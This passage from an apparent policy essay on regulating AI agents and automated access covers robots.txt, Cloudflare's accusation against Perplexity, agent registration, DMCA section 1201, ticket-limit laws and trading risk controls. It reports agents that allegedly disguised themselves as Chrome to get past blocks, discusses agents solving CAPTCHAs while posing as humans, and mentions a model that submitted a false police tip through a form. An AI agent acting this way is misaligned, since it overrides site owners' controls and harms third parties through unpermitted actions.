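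Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, examined 40 days of logs from their university's websites, including visits from 130 bots that declared their names. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter robots.txt instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

TollBit has found that about 15% of AI page fetches in Europe went to addresses that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it benefits from concern about this. The measure also makes newer agents look more compliant, because many site owners exclude bots by name, and an agent they have never heard of breaks no rule when it visits. PPC Land notes that a low count for a newer agent may only show that it is little known.

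Developers also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. OpenAI says the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks a question, because the user initiated the visit. Perplexity takes the same view of its equivalent. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file, including the one that acts for users. A site owner who reads "disallow" as "keep out" will therefore count as violations some visits that OpenAI and Perplexity consider legitimate.

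### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

This disagreement became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was reading pages whose owners had barred it. Site owners had complained that Perplexity's answers still drew on their pages after they had disallowed its two declared bots in robots.txt and blocked them.

Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity obeyed robots.txt by registering new domains that no search engine had indexed and barring all bots from them in that file. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare also saw visits from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, ChatGPT's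 bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared traffic.

A Perplexity spokesman called Cloudflare's report a sales pitch. The company argued that it is an assistant, not a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a user has asked about it. It also said that the millions of requests Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out remote browsers, and that Perplexity accounted for fewer than 45,000 of them a day.

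The new domains are good evidence that Perplexity obtained content from pages that had barred it, because it had no other obvious source. They are much weaker evidence about the millions of daily requests that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity by fingerprinting. The claim to be a user's assistant doesn't explain why the visitor presented itself as Chrome, but a need to get past blocks might.

Even if Perplexity had signed all its declared requests with Web Bot Auth, it couldn't have proved that it hadn't sent the unsigned ones. Signatures could help with rented browsers, because the draft lets an agent and a remote browser both sign the same request. If both companies chose to sign, a website would know which of BrowserBase's customers had sent the request.

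### Who chooses to register

The invented shop described earlier receives 9,500 harmless visits from agents and 500 abusive ones. We assume here that 60% of the harmless visits are signed but only 5% of the abusive ones, since resellers don't want the shop to recognise them.

| Agent visits | Harmless | Abusive | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 5,700 | 25 | 0.4% |
| Unsigned | 3,800 | 475 | 11.1% |

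In this example, signed visits are about 25 times less likely to be abusive than unsigned ones, but signing hasn't prevented any abusive purchases. The developers and users who sign are mostly those who would have behaved well anyway. The good conduct of registered agents doesn't prove that registration works unless there is evidence that the same agents behaved worse before they registered.

The shop can still use signatures to sort agents, letting signed ones through quickly and spending its effort on checking the rest. If it blocks every unsigned agent, it turns away eight harmless visits for each abusive one. In practice the ratio could be far worse, because Arkose Labs found that almost 98% of legitimate agent sessions disclosed no verified identity.

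The figures would also change once shops started to reward signatures. A reseller who could get past the checks by spending $10 on a domain would do so, and the 0.4% would rise. A signature stays informative only if agents lose something valuable when they misbehave, such as a long record of good conduct, which a new domain lacks.

### Trading algorithms in Europe and the United States

A legislature can avoid the selection problem by making registration compulsory, and the European Union has done this for trading algorithms. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and exchanges, has applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the regulator of any exchange where it does so. The firm's national regulator can demand a description of its strategies, trading limits and tests. Firms must also flag their orders so that the exchange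 can tell which ones came from an algorithm, which algorithm generated them and who was responsible.

The flag lets a regulator collect every order an algorithm placed over a year and check whether it cancels its large bids whenever a small offer sells. Patterns like this helped convict Coscia, though the flag doesn't show why an algorithm bid for 500 contracts. Exchanges must also record the client behind each order, which makes it harder to hide a scheme by placing the bait through one broker and the real orders through another. Firms assign the flags for their own algorithms, so a dishonest firm could give each half of a scheme a different flag, but both would still be traceable to the firm.

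Traders can't easily avoid registration, because exchanges accept orders only from members, who are responsible for the orders they send, including their clients'. Web servers accept requests from almost anyone, so compulsory registration on the web would need either a similar gatekeeper or a reliable way to detect unregistered agents.

In November 2015 the United States CFTC proposed a similar rule, Regulation AT (short for automated trading), but later abandoned it. The rule would have required firms to register with the CFTC if they traded by algorithm with direct electronic access to an exchange and weren't already registered. It also set out detailed duties to control and test trading programs. Most controversially, firms would have had to keep their source code available for the CFTC and the Department of Justice to inspect without a subpoena.

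Trading firms treat their code as their most valuable secret, and they objected strongly. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. The agency would need a subpoena or a special demand approved by the commissioners to see the code, and the rules would cover only firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo still opposed the source-code provision and became the agency's chairman the next year. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles that make exchanges responsible for controlling the risks of electronic trading.

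This is weak evidence against registration, because the CFTC had combined it with expensive controls and access to trade secrets. Registration would also have added less than it would on the web. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, for instance, already required each order to be labeled with its operator's ID and whether a person or a program had entered it. The CFTC would mainly have gained a clearer right to examine these firms before anything went wrong.

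### Anonymity, small developers and private gatekeepers

People can read most web pages without saying who they are, and a registration rule could end that for anyone who uses an agent. Meunier and Major accept that signing reduces anonymity. They advise that a key should represent a company or a role rather than an individual. When a popular agent visits a website, the website then learns only that the visitor is one of the agent's many users. A person who runs her own agent lacks this protection because she is its only user.

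Registration can also spoil research. A researcher cannot find out whether a shop charges some visitors more if the shop recognises her agent and always shows it the lowest price.

Privacy Pass, a standard from 2024, is a partial answer. An issuer checks a visitor once and gives her some tokens. When she uses one, the website can confirm that it is genuine, but neither the website nor the issuer can link it to her from the token alone. This works for a rule that limits how much each visitor may do, but it also removes most of the deterrent, since nobody can trace a token back to an abuser.

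Small developers complain that signing a request is easy but getting onto an approved list may be impossible. A version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* from early 2026 required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because Cloudflare had to be able to find the bot in its sampled data. A student who builds an agent for herself will never reach that number. PPC Land reports that applications to Cloudflare's directory have grown sevenfold since 2023 and that review is now automatic. That should shorten the wait for developers who qualify, but it doesn't help the student. Senator Warner's bill would let her register, but she would have to deal with a federal agency for a hobby project.

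The power of the company that keeps the list is a more serious problem. Cloudflare decides which category a bot belongs to, investigates breaches and sells the tools that block offenders. According to PPC Land, if a site owner disallows a category, Cloudflare can add the names of its bots to the site's robots.txt file and update them from its own directory. Cloudflare could therefore shut a bot out of many websites by moving it to another category, even if the sites' owners had never thought about that bot.

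Cloudflare can fairly reply that site owners choose these settings and that few of them could investigate bots themselves. Without a list, many would probably block all the automation they could detect. But when Cloudflare removes a developer from its list, it should at least give reasons and allow an appeal to somebody with no stake in the outcome. An open format for registries would also help, because site owners who distrusted Cloudflare's list could switch to another.

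Registration and proof of identity don't address abuse of a registered product. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and the signature is equally valid whether the agent is acting for an honest customer or a reseller. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem as servers seeing an intermediary instead of the user behind it.

The developer does know which account gave the order, and it could pass on a little of that knowledge without naming anyone. For each request, it could compute

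label = H(secret, user, shop)

where H is a function that scrambles its inputs into a code that nobody else can reverse or reproduce without the developer's secret. Ana would have the same label each time she visited one shop and a different label at every other shop. A shop could then limit or block a single user and leave the agent's other customers alone. The reseller could still open four hundred accounts with the developer, so the developer would have to do the work of linking accounts that the shop does now.

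### Identity checks for security researchers

AI companies use identity to distinguish between identical requests. Suppose two people ask a model to find a flaw in a web server and write a program that exploits it. One wants to test her employer's defences, and the other wants to break into somebody else's server. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their staff. Verified users can get help with security work that OpenAI restricts for others. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

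Prosecutors applying the Department of Justice's policy on good-faith research judge a researcher's purpose after the research is done. AI companies must decide whether to allow a request before the model answers, when identity is one of the few things they can check.

Proof of identity is better evidence of honest use when a company verifies security professionals than when a shop verifies customers. A security professional has a career to lose, so she can't easily replace her identity. The company also sees the whole conversation and can withdraw access if a verified user starts asking about a hospital network she has no legitimate reason to test. An exploit can also do far more damage than a resold console, so it is reasonable to turn away some honest people.

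Quite a few legitimate users will be unable to register or prove their identity. A hobbyist who looks for flaws in her spare time may have no employer to vouch for her, and a researcher may live in a country whose documents the identity checker doesn't accept. A criminal can get around the checks by stealing a verified account, or by downloading a somewhat weaker model and running it on his own computer.

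## Limits on tools and on what automation can do

A rule-maker who can't learn a visitor's purpose, and doesn't trust proof of identity to reveal it, can restrict what visitors are able to do. Some of these rules ban tools or methods that defeat a barrier, such as a program that breaks encryption. Others cap how much each person can use a service. Bans tend to make the rule-maker consider purpose again, because honest people often need the same tools as thieves. Caps mostly avoid that problem, but they work only if the platform can tell when two accounts belong to one person.

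### Copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) dates from 1998, when film and music companies feared that anyone who broke the encryption on a disc would share the method with everyone else. It therefore bans breaking a digital lock and, separately, supplying the tools to do it.

US copyright law prohibits circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes avoiding or bypassing a measure without the copyright owner's authority, according to the text reproduced in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. A measure counts as effective, even if it is weak, when it normally requires some information or process, "with the authority of the copyright owner", to gain access to the work. In 2000 a federal judge in New York ruled against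 a magazine that had published a program for decrypting DVDs, and rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to count.

The ban on supplying tools applies if a product or service, or any part of one, meets at least one of these tests:

1. Its maker "primarily designed or produced" it to circumvent an access control.
2. It has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention.
3. The supplier markets it for circumvention.

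None of these depends on why the buyer wants the program, so someone who sells a program made only for decrypting films breaks the law even if every customer owns the discs.

Purpose does matter in the exceptions. For example, a security tester may circumvent a lock if she does so solely for good-faith testing and with the permission of the computer's owner. The Librarian of Congress can also exempt groups of users for three years at a time, and has done so for blind people who need software to read e-books aloud. But these three-year exemptions don't protect anyone who supplies tools, so a company could be breaking the law by selling a blind reader a tool that she is allowed to use to unlock an e-book.

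### Reddit and Google against SerpApi

SerpApi runs automated Google searches and sells the results. In January 2025, Google introduced SearchGuard, which, according to PPC Land, sends a small program to browsers it doesn't recognise and requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser passes this challenge without the user noticing, but most mass-query software fails it. Google alleges that SerpApi makes its queries look human, solves the challenge in one browser, and shares the resulting authorization with others that never solved it.

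Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity, Oxylabs and AWMProxy in New York on 22 October 2025. It alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results instead of paying for a licence. Reddit (2025) says in its complaint that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after Reddit told it to stop. Google sued SerpApi in California on 19 December. Both suits relied on section 1201. The CFAA would have been a weak basis for either because anyone can open a page of search results.

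A few days before Google sued, Judge Sidney Stein rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files by ignoring them. Barry Sookman (2025) reports that Stein held that this didn't break section 1201. The judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn.

SearchGuard does turn visitors away, so it raised harder questions for the courts. On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims. She held that SearchGuard isn't protecting a copyrighted work when a page of results contains no copyrighted material, and Google can't bring that claim again. Some results do include copyrighted pictures, in the information boxes that Google calls Knowledge Panels. She dismissed the claim about those pictures because Google had failed to show that their owners had authorised SearchGuard,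 but she let Google try again.

Eleven days later, the New York judge let most of Reddit's case continue. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to other visitors. He found it plausible that some excerpts from Reddit posts were long and original enough for copyright, and that Reddit had authorised Google to protect them. He dismissed a claim under the separate ban on tools that defeat copy protection, because SearchGuard doesn't control what people do with a page once they have it. He also dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims, but let a conspiracy claim continue.

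Google filed a new complaint on 10 August, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it on 9 November. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that Google relied on its Reddit licence, deals with two unnamed companies and its own privacy policy, and that the judge found none sufficient. She gave Google until 30 November to amend the complaint again or lose the case for good. Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) stresses that the judge hasn't ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

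The two judges reached different results, but both accepted that posing as a human to get past SearchGuard can be circumvention, at least as the plaintiffs describe it. Neither case has reached trial, so the judges took the allegations as true. They differed over the Reddit licence, which helped Reddit in New York but not Google in California. Reddit had more support for its claim, including the terms its users accept and tens of thousands of posts that it wrote itself.

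The points the rulings share don't help much in separating acceptable scraping from abuse. Suppose a small business checks where its website ranks for "coffee grinder", and an AI company collects forum posts about grinders to avoid paying for them. SerpApi gets past SearchGuard in the same way for both. Under the California rulings, the small business could be in legal trouble if its results happen to include a licensed photograph, while the AI company could be safe if its results don't.

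The penalties also fit automation badly because damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Novaknown cites SerpApi's calculation that multiplying the minimum by Google's own count of queries gives $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion acts.

Google can fairly complain that it bears the cost of answering those queries and pays for some of the content SerpApi resells. But a ban on bypassing a barrier lets its owner decide who may study the pages behind it. Novaknown notes that one of Google's own paid search services is closed to new customers and shuts down on 1 January 2027, while another is open only to partners. A researcher who wants to measure whether Google favours its own products may therefore have no permitted way to collect enough results.

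### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, targets the harm more precisely. It forbids circumventing a control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order in which people buy. It also forbids selling tickets obtained that way if the person selling them took part in the circumvention, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and it doesn't require proof that the control protected a copyrighted work.

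The FTC brought its first cases under the Act in 2021. In August 2025, it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. According to Samaa TV, the FTC alleges that Key and its affiliates used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, despite a limit of six per buyer. They allegedly made more than $1.2 million by reselling 2,280 tickets to Swift's concerts in 2023.

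Key's defence was that people had bought the tickets using digital tools but no bots, according to Pollstar's *Judge Says FTC BOTS Act Case Against Reseller Can Proceed*. On 28 April 2026, Judge George Levi Russell III refused to dismiss the case and held that the Act can apply to purchases made without automation. He also rejected the argument that the Act is unconstitutionally vague (Mealey's, *Dismissal Denied In FTC Suit Over Alleged Violations Of Ticketmaster Purchase Limits*, 2026). In June he dismissed the resellers' separate suit against the FTC. Koenig (2026), in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*, explains that they can raise their constitutional arguments in the FTC's own case.

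The ruling makes the Act's name misleading, but it suits the law's purpose. A fan who misses a concert because a broker bought 273 seats is harmed whether or not the broker used a program.

Key also said that Ticketmaster doesn't really enforce its limits. The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* (2026) notes that the judge raised the issue of whether Ticketmaster had condoned the broker's tactics. The FTC made its own case against Key harder in September 2025, when it sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. If that is true, Key can argue that it didn't circumvent anything.

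In the next case, on 27 July 2026, the FTC filed its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia broker, together with a settlement. The complaint alleges that Elite exceeded the limit at more than 2,400 events between 2022 and 2025, bought over 86,000 tickets to them and made more than $3.5 million in profit. Elite used invented names, recruits' accounts, thousands of virtual card numbers and rented IP addresses. In one email, a co-owner told more than fifty recruits to "buy all we can" and to use a new account, card number and email address if they had already bought tickets to the same concert.

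The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) imposes a penalty of $10,758,000 on Elite and its owners, who neither admit nor deny the allegations. They have to pay only $300,000 if the financial statements they gave the FTC were truthful. The $300,000 is less than a tenth of the alleged profit, so another broker might still think the business is worth the risk.

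The order also bars them from using any automated software to buy tickets or any service to solve CAPTCHAs. Applied to everyone, this ban would stop a fan who automates a purchase for the hour when sales open, but here it puts almost no burden on the public because it binds only a few people accused of abuse.

That fan's position under the Act itself is less clear. Suppose her agent solves a CAPTCHA that Ticketmaster uses to enforce its limits, then buys two tickets when the limit is six. Read literally, the Act forbids circumventing the CAPTCHA even though she stays within the limit. The FTC's order against Elite is narrower, since it forbids circumvention only "in order to exceed" the limits. A court would be wise to read the Act the same way.

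### Hacking tools in British law

Britain takes a more openly intent-based approach to tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, covers any "article", including a program or data. It creates three offences, each with a maximum of two years in prison:

- making, adapting or supplying an article, intending someone to use it for a computer-misuse crime such as unauthorised access;
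- supplying one in the belief that someone is likely to use it that way;
- obtaining one in order to commit such a crime, or to supply it for one.

A company's security staff may run a program that tries common passwords against a server, so they can find weak passwords before a thief does. Banning the program would hurt the staff more than thieves, who would ignore the ban. Under section 3A, an employee and a thief can download the same file, and only the thief commits a crime. The prosecutor must prove what the person who downloaded it intended, so the law offers little help when the download is the only evidence.

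The section on supplying a tool in the belief that it is likely to be misused doesn't specify whether the supplier must believe this of some buyer or of a particular one. A company that sells 10,000 copies may be almost sure that some buyer will misuse the tool and equally sure that any particular buyer won't. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales lists factors to consider, including whether the supplier developed the tool mainly for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether it is widely used for lawful purposes. These factors resemble the three tests in section 1201, and a general-purpose product passes them easily.

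### An agent that can read a CAPTCHA

All of these laws are hard to apply to an AI agent that solves a CAPTCHA, because the agent's developer may never have built a tool for that purpose. A model that can read a menu from a photograph can also read distorted letters, and one that can find a parking space can pick out traffic lights. Removing the ability to solve CAPTCHAs would make the model worse at interpreting other images.

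The developer is therefore probably safe from the ban on supplying circumvention tools. It designed the agent to carry out tasks, people buy the agent for many uses besides getting past CAPTCHAs, and the developer can avoid marketing it for that purpose. The risk is greater if the developer adds a separate "stealth" setting that disguises the browser or rents home IP addresses. The ban also covers parts of products, so a court could look at the setting alone and ask whether it has other uses. Another company can still lawfully use the same model in an agent without such a setting.

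Solving a CAPTCHA is harder to classify. One argument is that the agent hasn't bypassed anything, because it supplied the letters in the picture as the page required. In 2004, a federal judge in New York used similar reasoning to hold that a company's use of someone else's valid password wasn't circumvention under section 1201. The opposing argument is that a CAPTCHA tests who is answering, so an agent posing as a person is like a visitor who fools a facial-recognition lock with a mask. This argument seems the better one if the agent hides what it is, but it is much weaker if the agent puts its name in every request, since the platform could have refused it.

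A court that finds circumvention must also decide who did it. In Reddit's case, the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, because it set the terms of the searches and ran them. A customer who tells an agent to buy a coffee grinder does little of either. But the Ninth Circuit held in August that Comet's user was the one accessing Amazon, and a developer would surely cite that decision to argue that the user also solved the CAPTCHA. If that argument succeeded, the customer would face at least $200 in damages for an act she didn't know about, though a court can reduce or cancel the award if she proves that she had no reason to think she was breaking the law.

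The shop would also need a copyrighted work behind the CAPTCHA. Its product photographs might be enough, even though the customer only wanted the grinder. In 2004, a federal appeals court refused to let a maker of garage-door openers use section 1201 against a rival's remote control, because opening one's own garage has nothing to do with infringing copyright. The Ninth Circuit has since declined to require a connection to infringement, so whether the photographs are enough may depend on where the shop sues.

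A workable alternative is to regulate what the agent does when it meets a CAPTCHA. Amazon's terms forbid agents to solve CAPTCHAs, and a developer can comply by having the agent stop and ask its user to solve them. This is awkward for a blind customer, who may be using an agent because she can't see the picture. Platforms with this rule should offer her another way to get past the CAPTCHA. The rule also depends on the developer to keep the pause, because someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can remove it.

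CAPTCHAs become a weaker technical barrier every year. A CAPTCHA works only while software can't easily solve it, but section 1201 can prohibit bypassing it even after that. Platforms may therefore rely more on the legal ban as CAPTCHAs fail, and in that case the ban will mostly deter honest developers who worry about lawsuits.

### Caps on requests and purchases

A cap restricts everyone equally. The most common one on the web is a rate limit. Many servers give each visitor a stock of credits, take one for each page, and add new ones at a steady pace. Suppose a visitor starts with 20 credits and receives another every two seconds, up to a maximum of 20. The most pages she can fetch in t seconds is

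pages = 20 + t/2

When a visitor's credits run out, the server refuses their requests for a while. A customer who looks at 60 pages in an evening never notices the limit, but a scraper collecting a million pages needs about 23 days. The server can apply the limit without determining whether either visitor is a program or what the pages are for.

If the scraper rents 1,000 home connections and the server counts each as a separate visitor, the scraper needs to fetch only 1,000 pages through each and finishes in about 33 minutes. An office whose 200 employees share one address has the opposite problem, because the server counts them all as one visitor.

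A purchase limit works in the same way. In this invented example, a shop has 1,000 consoles and allows two per customer.

| Buyers | Consoles wanted | Bought under the limit | Bought if each reseller has 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 customers who want one each | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 30 families who want three each | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 resellers who want 40 each | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 1,290 | 880 | 1,260 |

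Without the limit, buyers want more consoles than the shop has. With the limit, every customer gets at least one, and the ten resellers get 20 between them. In the last column, each reseller splits his order across 20 accounts. Demand again exceeds the stock, and the limit now restrains only the families.

According to the FTC, Elite used 55 accounts to buy about 327 tickets to a Benson Boone concert in Arkansas. The limit was six tickets per account, so 55 accounts could buy up to 330. Elite could therefore get more than fifty times the limit without any single account exceeding it.

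Opening another account is worthwhile if

limit × profit per item > cost of another account

If a shop limits each account to two consoles and a reseller makes $100 on each console, an account is worth $200 to him. If a new email address and card number cost him $5, he will open as many accounts as he can. Suppose the shop instead requires a payment method that costs $150 to replace, perhaps because a bank has checked the holder's identity. The reseller still makes $50 per account at a limit of two, but he loses $50 at a limit of one. So a purchase cap and proof of identity can work together even if neither is enough alone.

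A limit per card is weak, because a broker can generate thousands of virtual card numbers. A limit per verified bank account is better, but the shop needs the bank or card company to tell it when two numbers draw on the same account. This limit also excludes customers without a bank account and lets a payment company see more of what people buy.

Caps burden heavy users even when they are honest. A youth club that wants ten consoles looks like a small reseller. The shop could let such buyers apply for a higher limit, but then it has to ask who they are and what the consoles are for. That is reasonable if only a few customers need the exception. For web pages, charging for requests above the limit may be better than refusing them, because large projects can continue and the fee covers the extra load. It would still exclude a student without a grant who is studying prices.

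The right limit also changes as AI improves. An agent that compares forty grinders before buying one may look at more pages in a minute than its user would in an evening, and a limit based on human browsing would stop it. AI also makes accounts cheaper to open, because an agent can fill in the forms. If the cost of an account falls from $5 to 50 cents, a limit that barely kept resellers out of a low-profit market no longer does. Legislators would be unwise to write such limits into a statute, but they could require platforms to publish and revise them, so that users can see whether a limit reflects real costs.

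### Limits on an agent's authority

The caps above protect a platform from its visitors. A customer can also limit her own agent through the permissions in its OAuth token. Ana's token might let Basket read the shop's catalogue and place one order of up to $60 before six o'clock. If a malicious page tricks Basket into ordering 400 consoles, the shop still refuses the order.

The payment can carry a limit too. In September 2025, the payments company Stripe introduced a token for purchases by AI agents that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. A limit of $60 per order still lets an agent place a hundred orders by mistake and spend $6,000, so Ana also needs a limit on the total.

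Technical limits are more reliable than instructions to the agent. Anthropic had told its model not to do several things on live web pages but forgot to rule out submitting forms, and the model submitted a false tip to the police. A browser that couldn't submit forms would have prevented this without anyone having to foresee it. But it would also block permitted tasks that require forms, such as buying a grinder, and users have to let an agent do more if they want it to be more useful.

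Narrow tokens are meant to keep an agent within the limits its user sets. They don't restrain a reseller, because he sets those limits himself. The shop's purchase limit is for users who try to buy more than the shop allows. If Ana lets Basket buy three consoles and the shop allows two, the lower number should apply.

### Risk controls and order limits in trading

Financial regulators have long used both kinds of limit on automated traders. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the market access rule. It covers brokers that can send orders to an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker's systems must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the customer past a preset credit limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be an accidental duplicate. The broker must control these checks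 itself and can't leave them to the customer.

Knight Capital, a large trading firm, showed why such checks matter. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused its system to keep sending orders to buy and sell shares without recognising that it had already filled the customer orders behind them. While trying to complete 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. It had set a $2 million limit for the account collecting the unwanted shares, but its systems kept sending orders after the account passed the limit. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule, and the SEC didn't have to show that anyone meant to disturb the market.

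Risk controls can also prevent some spoofing. In the earlier example, a trader's agent was told to sell ten futures contracts and bid for 500 to make demand look strong. If her broker limits the agent to selling ten contracts, the agent can't place the bid. But a market maker has to buy and sell all day, so a broker can't restrict its program this way. A limit on order size wouldn't have stopped Coscia, because his average order on ICE was about 40 contracts, which is ordinary for a professional trader.

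A closer match for spoofing is a limit on how many orders a trader may place for each trade. The EU requires exchanges to have one, and the technical standard under MiFID II defines the ratio as

order-to-trade ratio = (orders / trades) − 1

Exchanges calculate the order-to-trade ratio both by number and by volume. A trader who places 100 orders, two of which trade, has a ratio by number of 49 (100 divided by two, minus one). The limit on this ratio seems to target spoofers' habit of cancelling orders, without requiring proof of intent.

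A limit of 20 untraded orders per trade would have let Coscia continue but stopped an honest fast trader who cancels 98% of orders, which is a ratio of 49. On ICE, Coscia traded on about 124 of his 24,814 large orders and roughly 3,527 of his 6,782 small ones. If each of those orders counts as one trade, his ratio was only about 7.7, because he traded on so many of his small orders.

Measuring the ratio by volume works better. Coscia's average order was 39.8 contracts and his average trade was 2.5, which puts his ratio at very roughly 137. An honest trader whose orders and trades are the same size still has a ratio of 49. A limit of 100 would separate these two, but a spoofer who knew about it could make extra, genuine trades until his ratio fell below 100. Those trades would cost him some fees and trading losses, so the limit would make spoofing less profitable but not impossible.

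Market makers have to update their bids and offers constantly, so exchanges often allow them a higher ratio. This is fairly safe because market makers sign agreements with the exchange, which can check whether they keep them. A website that wanted to give a higher limit to price-comparison agents would first have to decide which agents deserve it.

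## The three kinds of rule applied to one case

In this invented case, a concert hall puts 1,000 tickets on sale at ten o'clock, and 20,000 visitors are waiting on its website. Of these, 12,000 are people using the site themselves, 6,000 are AI agents each buying for one fan, and 2,000 are resellers' sessions of the same agent software. The hall wants the tickets to go to people who will attend.

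Assume at first that every visitor wants one ticket and that the hall puts them in random order. Each has a one in twenty chance of getting it, so on average people get 600 tickets, fans' agents 300 and resellers 100. If the hall served the fastest visitors first, the 8,000 agents might take every ticket before a person finished typing, in which case resellers would get about 250.

The ticket industry already expects agents like the ones the fans use. In *AI in Ticketing*, a deliberately provocative post, the ticketing consultant Chambers (2026) says "good bots" include agents that weigh price against location and complete the purchase for a customer.

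### A ban on buying for resale

Suppose the hall forbids buying a ticket with the intent to resell it at a profit. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster checks whether purchases come from verifiable accounts with unique cards and IP addresses, and sometimes sends a code to the buyer's phone. The hall could use the same checks to help count buyers, but they wouldn't show what a buyer will do with a ticket. At ten o'clock, the ban therefore stops only resellers who stay away because they fear punishment later.

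Better evidence appears when the tickets go up for resale. Suppose the resellers list all 100 of theirs, and 5% of the 900 fans who got tickets list theirs too because they fell ill or had to work. That makes 145 listings, of which 45 (31%) come from fans. If plans change for 15% of fans, more than half of the listings (135 of 235) come from fans.

Who suffers from this uncertainty depends on who has the burden of proof. If the hall must prove intent, it will concentrate on sellers with many listings, and a reseller who spreads his tickets over enough accounts will escape. If every seller must prove an innocent reason, the hall will catch more resellers, but 45 fans will have to document an illness or a change of shift. A reasonable compromise is for the hall to show a pattern, as regulators do in spoofing cases, before asking the seller to explain it.

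Evidence of abuse can come late. On 15 October 2026, the US government sued REPS & Co., a ticket broker in San Diego. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) describes the allegation that REPS bought 7,624 tickets to a single concert in 2023 and made $833,323 by reselling them, or about $109 a ticket. *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026) reports that REPS sold through StubHub, SeatGeek and Vivid Seats, so Ticketmaster's records would not have shown all of its sales. Prosecutors also cite an internal "Error Bible" on evading Ticketmaster's limits. Such a document would be excellent evidence of purpose, but investigators usually see one only after they already suspect the firm.

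The ban doesn't filter visitors during the sale, so its effect on who gets tickets depends on how well it deters resellers. If fear of a penalty prevents half of the resellers' sessions, 19,000 visitors remain and resellers get about 53 tickets. If it prevents only a tenth, resellers get 91.

Deterring a large broker takes a very large penalty. Prosecutors say REPS made at least $120.8 million from high-demand shows. A broker that saw a one-in-five chance of having to pay would still expect to profit unless the penalty exceeded $604 million. If the chance were one in two, about $242 million would be enough. Few brokers could pay either sum, and Elite, the Georgia broker, may pay only $300,000.

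### Admitting only registered agents

Suppose instead that the hall admits people and registered agents, and that 80% of fans' agents register but only 30% of resellers' do.

| Visitors | Waiting | Admitted | Tickets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12,000 | 12,000 | 690 |
| Fans' agents | 6,000 | 4,800 | 276 |
| Resellers' agents | 2,000 | 600 | 34 |
| Total | 20,000 | 17,400 | 1,000 |

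The resellers now make up about 11% of agent traffic, down from 25%, and get 34 tickets instead of 100. But the hall has shut out 1,200 fans because of the software they chose.

This result comes entirely from the gap between the two registration rates. If 80% of resellers' agents registered too, resellers would again make up 25% of the admitted agents, and the hall would have excluded the 1,200 fans with almost no benefit.

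Resellers will register for a presale if doing so takes little money or effort. In October, the singer RAYE invited fans to sign up for a presale at London's Royal Albert Hall, which holds about 5,000 people, and the list reached 1.8 million sign-ups. RAYE blamed scalpers using AI bots, according to Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026). She dropped the original presale process, as IBTimes UK's *RAYE Changes Ticket Pre-Sale After 'AI Bots' and Scalpers Flood Sign-Ups* (2026) reports. It isn't clear how many of the sign-ups were fake, and a popular singer attracts many real fans.

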